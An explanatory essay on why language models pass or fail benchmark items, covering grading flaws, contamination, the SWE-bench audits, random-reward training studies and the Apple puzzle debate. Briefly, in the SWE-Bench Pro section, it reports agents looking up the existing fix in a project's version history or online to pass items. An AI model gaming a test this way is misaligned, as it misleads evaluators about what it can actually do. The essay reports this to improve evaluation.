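# Why AI Models Pass or Fail Benchmark Tasks, and Why It Is Hard to Explain

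## What does a benchmark score record, and what would explain it?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, developers quote the results when they release a model, and policymakers use them to judge what the technology can do. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. It does not explain why the model got any particular task right or wrong, and often the model's developers do not know either.

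The difficulty of explaining a score starts with how language models are made. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers take a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and tune them until the network predicts the next word well on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Nobody writes rules for fractions or French verbs into the program. The model acquires any ability to handle them during training, in a form that no one designed.

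The model processes text as tokens, which are chunks that are sometimes whole words and sometimes single characters. A separate program splits the text into tokens based on which characters often occur together. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the decimal 9.11, which often becomes three tokens: "9", "." and "11". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats the process. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model trained to write these steps is called a reasoning model.

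Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether each answer passes, and the score is the share of items passed. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, the grader checks whether the model's final answer exactly matches the answer key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

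### One item, from prompt to mark

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constructed item to show how many decisions lie between a question and its score. The item asks "Which animal is a mammal?" and gives four options: great white shark, bottlenose dolphin, rainbow trout and common octopus. The evaluation program first builds a prompt, listing the options with or without the letters A to D. The model turns the prompt into probabilities. The program may then compare the probabilities of the full phrases, such as "bottlenose dolphin" and "rainbow trout", and take the most probable as the model's choice. It may instead compare only the probabilities of "(A)", "(B)", "(C)" and "(D)", or let the model write freely and extract an answer from the text. If the choice matches the answer key, the program writes a 1 in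 the results file, and otherwise a 0.

The same model can score 1 on a question under one scoring procedure and 0 under another, sometimes for reasons unrelated to what the question tests. For example, if the program multiplies token probabilities without correcting for length, an answer option with more tokens tends to be at a disadvantage.

A score of 1 or 0 records very little of this. A near tie between dolphin and trout produces the same mark as complete certainty. The score also leaves out the exact prompt, the chain of thought, the tools and time the model had, and any sign of whether a second run would have given the same result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should publish every item's content, test conditions, model response and score statistics. They have collected more than 10 million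 responses in that form. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared file format with fields for the model, the generation settings and the meaning of the score, but prompt-by-prompt outputs are optional.

A recorded pass leaves out as much about how a model reached its answer as a recorded failure does. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that when every answer on a mathematics benchmark is a number, the grader never looks at the reasoning. At least in older models, that reasoning could be wrong even when the answer was right. Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that researchers checking multiplication by systems of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation found wrong intermediate steps behind some correct products.

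### What the average hides

Averaging the marks removes still more. Here are two invented models on six invented items.

| Item | Subject | Question length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | Long | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | Arithmetic | Long | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Arithmetic | Short | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Reading | Short | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | Reading | Short | Fail | Pass |
| 6 | Reading | Long | Fail | Fail |
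| **Score** | | | **50%** | **50%** |

Model A passes the arithmetic items, and Model B passes the short ones. An explanation has to account for the passes and failures in each column, and the scores in the bottom row don't help with that. Six items are too few to establish either pattern, because some feature will fit by luck. Equal scores guarantee only that A alone passes as many items as B alone does. Those numbers can be large, and two models that each score 70% could differ on as many as 60% of the items.

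Real models with similar scores can pass different items. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared answers on two question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and found that models of similar accuracy gave different answers on 16 to 66% of items, or 16 to 38% among models scoring above 60%. These figures include items that both models got wrong in different ways, so they overstate how often one passes and the other fails. Luo and colleagues compared passes directly. Two models of the same size, OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on a collection of reasoning tasks, a gap of seven items in 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives, and Smaug on logical deduction.

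An average score also does little to predict whether a model will solve a particular problem. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Suppose we pick two AIME problems, one known to be very easy and the other very hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the 79.8% gives no basis for an informed estimate of how the model will do on either. Using it as the estimate for both would probably be too low for the easy problem and too high for the hard one.

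### Scores and the abilities behind them

People care, as Kearns puts it, whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file a tax return or teach a child. They seldom care about the particular test items. A benchmark's construct is the ability its builders set out to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that ability rather than something else. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

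The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* uses a stricter, causal definition, under which the construct must exist and differences in it must produce the differences in scores. The chapter gives a hypothetical example of a coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The top models are those that had the site in their training data. This is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Rerunning the benchmark would not expose it, because memorised answers are also stable.

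Under the causal definition, a claim that a benchmark has construct validity is a claim about why models pass or fail across its items. If nobody can explain individual results, people who make this claim can only hope that models mostly pass and fail for the intended reasons.

### Four answers to "why did it fail?"

People who ask why a model failed may want different things. They may suspect a fault in the test. They may want to know which demand of the task the model could not meet, or what strategy, meaning procedure, led it to the wrong answer. Or they may want to know what computation inside the network produced the output. One well-known error can be examined in all four ways. When asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answers 9.11. Sandoval (2025) analyzes this error in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*.

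The test's answer key is correct, since 9.8 is larger than 9.11, though 9.11 would come later as a software version. The format is more questionable. When Sandoval labeled the question and answer with "Q:" and "A:", the model was wrong in all 1,000 runs. When he gave the same question as plain text ending in "Answer:", it was right in all 1,000. The model was set to pick its most probable token every time, so each set of 1,000 runs is closer to one observation repeated than to 1,000 separate observations. A benchmark using the first template would record a failure and one using the second would record a pass, even though the template should not matter if the benchmark is meant to measure how well the model compares decimals.

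The model's results fit poorly with an explanation by demand, which would be that the item requires a grasp of place value and the model lacks it. The model passes the item under the plain format, and even with "Q:" and "A:" it correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25.

The error is usually attributed to reading the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, which makes 9.11 seem larger than 9.8 because 11 is larger than 8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* gives a version of this explanation in which the model compares the final tokens. But a model that always did this would also pick 8.12, 7.85 and 3.25, and this model did not. The explanation needs, at least, a further condition for when the model uses this strategy.

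Sandoval studied the computation by intervening in the network itself. The model processes text in 32 successive layers, each with an attention component that carries information between tokens. Copying the attention output of layer 10 from a successful run into a failing one corrected the answer every time, and copying in the other direction produced the error every time. This is good evidence that something at this point in the network determines the answer, but it comes from one small model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) judges that current methods are still far from explaining all that these models do.

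These accounts can all be true at once. For example, a format could trigger a bad strategy, and a particular computation could carry it out. *Understanding Large Language Models* draws on David Marr's 1982 scheme, which separates the problem a system solves from the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same levels to AI. Marr's scheme leaves out the possibility people most easily forget, a faulty test, because it covers only the system under study.

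Benchmark builders now often use another model to classify failures. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a judge model reads each attempt that scored below 0.6 and assigns one of five labels, including one for declining the task or returning nothing. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows that such labels can be badly wrong. One mathematics item involves dogs that each have 13 puppies "with spots", and its answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations dropped the words "with spots", which changed the correct answer to 99 out of 900, or 11%. Models reading the Bengali gave that answer, and the grader marked it wrong. In 27 of 32 sampled failures on this item and a sister item with the same defect, the judge attributed the failure to the model noticing a detail and then dropping it. In two rounds of review, native speakers found that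 fault in only 4 and 8 of the 32.

Across Beesetty's whole sample, the judge and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer showed this fault (0.09). People could apply the category more consistently, with two sets of human reviewers agreeing at 0.66. The judge's instructions caused most of the problem. When the same judge model received the wording given to the humans, its agreement with the second set of reviewers reached 0.64. A second model can therefore sort failures usefully, but a published breakdown of "reasoning errors" deserves little weight until someone has checked the labels against human judgments.

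### Predicting a result and explaining it

People can forecast a result without understanding it. Zhou and colleagues discuss assessors, models that learn from past results to estimate whether another model will pass a given item. An assessor may forecast well on familiar kinds of item, but the features it relies on are hard to interpret, so its user learns that a failure is likely but not what would prevent it. Assessors also tend to do worse out of distribution, meaning on tasks or benchmarks that were not used to build them.

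Sandoval's repair has the opposite weakness. It explains in detail why the model wrongly compares 9.8 and 9.11, but a reader could not have used it to predict that the model would compare 8.7 and 8.12 correctly. The model made the same sort of error with 10.9 and 10.11, and there the repair failed completely. Sandoval suspects that the tokenizer treats two-digit numbers differently. This may be true, but it is a new hypothesis that the original explanation did not include. Zhou and colleagues' method, which rates the demands of each item, aims to both predict and explain results.

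A good explanation of benchmark results has to cover passes as well as failures. The comparisons the model got right made the whole-number strategy less convincing. The explanation also has to hold on items that nobody used in devising it, because someone with enough features to choose from can find an explanation for almost any set of marks. And it should name a change that would reverse the result. Sandoval could do that for one pair of numbers. For the puppies, an easy test would be to put "with spots" back into the Bengali, run the strongest models again, and see whether they answer 89%.

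## When is a pass or a failure caused by the test itself?

The grader produced false failures when it rejected correct answers to the Bengali puppies question. A false pass is the opposite error, where a model gets credit without doing what the item was supposed to require. Neither result is much evidence about the ability being tested, so it makes sense to look for both before asking what a model can't do. But *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out that builders rarely revise a benchmark after releasing it.

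### How a test gives the wrong mark

In one item from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, the task is to find the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The grader that Truong and colleagues examined accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the prices in the question have two decimals. It also failed to match "15.0" with "15", or "3 PM" with "15:00". Because it took the last number in a response as the answer, a correct response could fail if it ended by restating a figure from the question.

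Sometimes the question itself is flawed. One Thai exam item requires counting the nouns in a passage. The correct answer is seven, but the software that scanned the exam misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which left no correct option. Some medical items refer to a photograph that the benchmark doesn't include, and others require the "second most common" condition without specifying a place or year. A few items have no solution, including some of the puzzles in a 2025 study of reasoning models.

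The simplest cause of false passes is guessing. A model that can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions, and guesses at random on the other 40, will score 70 on average. Misinterpreting a prompt can also raise a model's score. One item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses slang to request a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" in the technology business. Models that failed to interpret "bird" as a woman wrote about actual birds, and so scored better on avoiding harmful stereotypes.

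A grader may also check too little. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders by feeding them wrong results. In τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, 57 of 146 items had graders that were too weak. For 24 of those, an agent that did nothing passed the check on the final state of the database. The problem was rarer in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the graders for 6 of 66 items accepted a corrupted output.

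Contamination also produces false passes, because models can repeat memorized answers. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that models generally scored higher on contaminated items and lower on badly written ones, though not on every benchmark. These errors can partly cancel in an average, so a plausible score is not evidence that the items are sound.

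### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark released in 2023. Its items come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each item began as an issue (a user's report of a problem) that a developer later resolved by changing the code. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

That change must then pass every test in two sets, neither of which is shown to the model. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the model has not broken anything else.

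The developers wrote these tests to check the original fix, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. In one item, a user reports that the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called "copy". The tests require a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the model cannot see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such items. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench items, with three rating each. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any item in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark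 to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty, so OpenAI had probably removed impossible items, not just hard ones.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in model releases, and the research group Epoch AI judged the benchmark's error rate "relatively low". By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark's tasks, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

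The audit covered 138 items that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the items.

| Result of the audit | Share of audited items | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the original fix that the description never states | 35.5% | 49 |
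| Tests check extra functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

An item from the Pylint project illustrates the first flaw. The issue is a request for diagrams that show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests check what it does. The second flaw affects an item from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three separate problems in one function, but the item describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

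The 138 audited items are 27.6% of the benchmark, and 59.4% of 138 is 82 items, or 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, about 14 items above the best model's 80.9%.

The 59.4% applies only to the items OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose items that o3 tended to fail, so flaws that cause failures should be more common among them than in the whole benchmark. If 59.4% of all 500 items had such flaws, 297 items would be flawed, and a model scoring 80.9% would have passed at least about 200 of them despite the flaws. The 16.4% is better read as a minimum for the whole benchmark, since the audit did not cover the other 362 items.

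Those items may well have the opposite flaw, tests that are too weak, because models tend to pass such items. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. The new tests rejected about 20% of the code changes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Some of the rejected changes may have been correct, because new tests can also be too strict. But an error close to this size would matter more than the last six points of progress.

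### How models pass items that should be impossible

Models can pass some flawed items, contrary to the assumption behind the 83.6% ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had classed as almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model recalled in its chain of thought that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

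OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every item, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reconstructed one fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an item's description and fix when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes, so OpenAI used a separate judge to check that it hadn't revealed them to the other models.

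This is strong evidence that the models had seen these particular items or the code behind them, but we can't tell from it how many of their passes depended on memory. A model can remember a fix that it could also have worked out, and a good programmer might guess an unstated function name. Still, when the tests require a detail that nobody could infer, we should expect an honest and capable programmer to fail, so a pass is a reason to suspect contamination.

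### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 items in four programming languages, taken, like those in Verified, from the histories of real projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen items and found that the tests were often too lenient. One item asks for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply an address. The tests for another item pass only if the code evaluates the statement that 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4 as false, although it is true.

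OpenAI's own audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July 2026, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious items for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each item, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized these results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

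The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 items, but the agents judged only 531 items sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, explain some of these passes. The agents gave them as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 items. That leaves at least 26 passes on items with some other main fault, such as overly strict tests or a misleading description. The same calculation with the engineers' figures leaves at least 36. Some of those items may have been unfair but still possible to pass. Models may also have known the fix already or found it during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, documents agents that looked up the existing fix in the project's version history or online, in set-ups that did not prevent this.

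Later repairs produced different counts of defective items. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes one revision that changed 102 of 119 publicly reported problem items, including 75 changed because their tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 items (66%) and kept 642. The counts differ so much partly because a defect can be worth repairing without making an item impossible, so any error rate quoted for a benchmark should come with a definition of what counted as an error.

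The repairs also had to correct a problem caused by an earlier attempt to prevent false failures. Hidden tests can demand details that a task doesn't state, so the builders of SWE-bench Pro added a list of requirements to each item. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the longer lists often copied out the original fix, which made false passes more likely.

### Finding faulty items from the marks

Expert review of this sort is slow. Truong and colleagues, a group at Stanford, use the pattern of marks to decide which items the experts should read first. They start from an assumption that people make whenever they report a single average, which is that the benchmark measures one ability. Under the simplest model in item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, the chance that a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty z is

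1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The chance of passing rises with ability on every item, easy or hard. Across many models, those that pass one item should therefore be more likely to pass any other. An item that strong models tend to fail and weak models tend to pass breaks this pattern. The popsicle question would break it if the stronger models were the ones that wrote "$7.00".

The group averaged the correlations between each item's marks and those of every other item, then gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real flaw. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents 84% as the result for all nine benchmarks, but the paper gives it as the maximum. The figure is the share of flagged items that were faulty, so it doesn't show how many faulty items the method missed. On GSM8K, where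 reviewers had already marked 88 of 997 items as invalid, the method found faulty items quickly at first and then much more slowly, and none of the three statistics the group tried caught them all.

This method can't detect some faults. If every model fails an item, or every model passes it, there is no variation to correlate with anything. An item that strong models have all memorized could appear to have no fault. The method may also flag a sound item because it tests a different ability from the rest. It needs results from many models, and the group recommends 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations.

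They also had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K items, and people checked its judgments. About 30 items were invalid, roughly 28 because of faulty grading, one because the question was ambiguous, and one because the answer key was wrong. Reading the questions alone would have missed nearly all of these problems. Invalid items can greatly affect a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before a revision of the benchmark's items and second from the top afterwards.

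### Contamination and the random-reward experiments

Contamination can't be detected from a benchmark item alone, so researchers have to test the model for it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first part of a problem and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word. The table shows their results when the model was given the first 60% of a problem.

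| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the question. The comparison with Llama makes it unlikely that the problems are just easy to complete. Qwen's recall fails on the two newest tests. A recall score of zero is less informative than a high one, because a model could have learned the answers, or a paraphrase of the problem, without being able to recite the text.

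Wu and colleagues were trying to explain a result from a few weeks earlier, in which random rewards improved a model's mathematics. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more probable. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded answers at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo, two other model families, gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, rewards not based on the true answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

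Shao and colleagues think that training strengthened Qwen's existing, useful habit of writing its reasoning as computer code, though it cannot run the code. Qwen's accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the frequency of the habit from 65% to over 90%.

A proposed explanation for why rewards given by coin toss can strengthen a model's habits is that the training method limits how far it raises a token's probability in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. The limit therefore restrains unlikely choices more than likely ones, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

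Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think that it strengthens memory on MATH-500. They generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. They also found that part of the MATH-500 gain was an artefact of formatting. The untrained model did much worse with the official chat template, so some of the training only restored a score it could already reach without the template.

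Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) supported the memory explanation in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* by locating layers inside Qwen that seem to trigger recall of stored answers. But they counted a question as leaked if the model failed it before training and passed it afterwards, which comes close to assuming their conclusion. On LiveMathBench, their clean comparison, the gains were small, and the same questions improved whichever reward they used. They attributed this to better formatting or abilities the model already had.

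Two studies show that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In one of them, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained such gains in Llama models too, and calculated that the update limit has too small an effect to teach a model anything. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

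Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, then found gains on newly generated problems, where there was no answer to remember. They gave two versions of OLMo, saved at different stages of its training, the same written answers with the same random rewards. The later version improved more, by an average of 13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 against 0.6 with another. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from something in the model. These averages are a better guide than the study's most striking figure, a rise from 13.5% to 80.0%, which is the best of 16 runs. Picking the best run requires the correct answers that the training withheld.

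*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits. The cause of the gains does seem uncertain, but Qwen's contamination with MATH-500 is much better established, and it makes a rise in Qwen's score on that benchmark poor evidence of improved reasoning. The experimenters controlled the training and could inspect the model, yet they still disagree about why it passed more items.

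### How much is left to explain?

As models improve, a growing share of their failures will tend to come from faults in the test. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Even if those included all 82 items with known flaws, the flaws would account for only a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 items, and if those include all 82 flawed ones, the flaws account for 86% of its failures. If it instead passes 31 of the flawed items, the number of near-impossible items that GPT-5.2 solved, it has 51 failures on flawed items and about 45 on the others. The slow progress that prompted OpenAI's audit is what we would expect when a growing share of failures comes from the test.

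Removing faulty items helps less with passes caused by the test than with failures. It removes passes that come from weak tests, but a perfectly written item can still be in a model's training data. Inspecting items without running models on them also misses some faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* first used an AI agent to compare each item's instructions with its tests, which flagged 161 items. It then ran four combinations of model and software on every item and used a judge model to decide whether the model or the item was to blame for each failure, which flagged 39 more. As in Beesetty's study, people still need to check such verdicts.

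The engineers found no serious flaw in the other 56 audited items in SWE-bench Verified. In 64 attempts at each, o3 did not solve them reliably, and neither an unfair test nor a missing detail in the description seems to explain why.

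## Does a failure show that the model lacks the ability?

OpenAI's o3 may have failed the 56 sound items because it couldn't fix those bugs. Or it may have been able to fix them but slipped partway through, or needed a tool or more time. The score is 0 in every case. In 2025, after a team at Apple tested reasoning models on a set of puzzles, researchers disagreed about which of these possibilities explained the failures, even though anyone can check each step of an answer to the puzzles.

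### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning models perform as a problem gets harder. They considered mathematics benchmarks unsuitable because of contamination and because researchers can't adjust the difficulty of the items, so they used four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
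|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space, sliding or jumping forward only | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
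| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, without tools, and had to write out its full list of moves. A simulator then played the moves in order, and the attempt failed if any move was illegal.

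On small puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the fall started at seven or eight disks. The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The team concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks, and that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

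An essay in Communications of the ACM, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, went further and called the chances of such models reaching artificial general intelligence "truly remote". The essay concedes that many people also make mistakes on the eight-disk puzzle, and few of us would conclude that those people can't reason.

### The objections and Apple's replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), published on 10 June and written mostly by Claude Opus, is the best-known reply. Its most damaging objection was that the Apple team had tested models on unsolvable versions of River Crossing and counted every answer as a failure. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three.

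Apple's team has since dropped them, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves, and that the first illegal move came as early as the fourth move. This is the strongest part of Apple's case, because 11 moves fit easily within any output limit, and a model that gets 99% of its moves right would complete all 11 about 90% of the time.

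The objection about output limits has turned out to be weaker. Lawsen first assumed that models write out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would exhaust the 64,000-token limit at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models write the long list only once, at the end, and Lawsen corrected the comment. Lawsen had also given a figure of five tokens per move but used ten in the formulas. At ten tokens per move, the final list takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 40,950 for twelve. The list alone doesn't exceed the limit until thirteen disks, so its length can't explain a collapse at eight.

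Lawsen then suggested that models stop early even when they could continue, and quoted an output that read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That probably accounts for some failures, but stopping early doesn't produce illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 to 50 of the 255 needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

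The third objection was to the demand for complete lists of moves. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They did so with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The Apple team answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. This is a fair point, because although the program shows that the model has the solution in some form, the model could have memorized it.

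Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also gave the models an algorithm for solving the puzzle, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The team took this as further evidence of a weakness in reasoning, because following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. Critics argue instead that if a model fails at the same point even when given the algorithm, planning was not what held it back. The two sides disagree partly about whether carrying out a known procedure for hundreds of steps counts as reasoning.

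The result is also less clear for Checker Jumping than for Tower of Hanoi. The algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has to do a lot of searching.

### The July 2025 replication

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. To avoid requiring a long answer in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at just four disks and mostly made legal moves in loops.

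This is good evidence against output limits as the main cause. It doesn't rule out accumulated slips, because one wrong move in any of the short answers still spoils the whole solution.

In River Crossing, the team used only puzzles that have a solution, and Gemini solved them with as many as 100 pairs. The 100-pair puzzle had a simple solution despite its size, because the boat held four people. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Each actor always stays with their agent, so no crossing can break the safety rule. The hardest puzzle was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat for three.

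Gemini also had little trouble with puzzles that use a two-person boat, and Apple's 11-move puzzle is of this kind. The early collapse in River Crossing may therefore have been a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

### How small errors can produce a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of earlier moves, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting t moves right in a row is p^t. The table applies this formula to Tower of Hanoi.

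| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. In the 99.9% column, success drops from 60% with nine disks to 36% with ten and 1.7% with twelve, although the model is equally accurate on each move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be great on an ordinary benchmark but makes failure inevitable on a task with thousands of steps.

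By the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to one half as ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy on each move. That is about 690 moves at 99.9% accuracy and 6,900 at 99.99%. This gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point would barely change the score on a benchmark of short questions, but it gives the model the same chance of success on tasks ten times as long.

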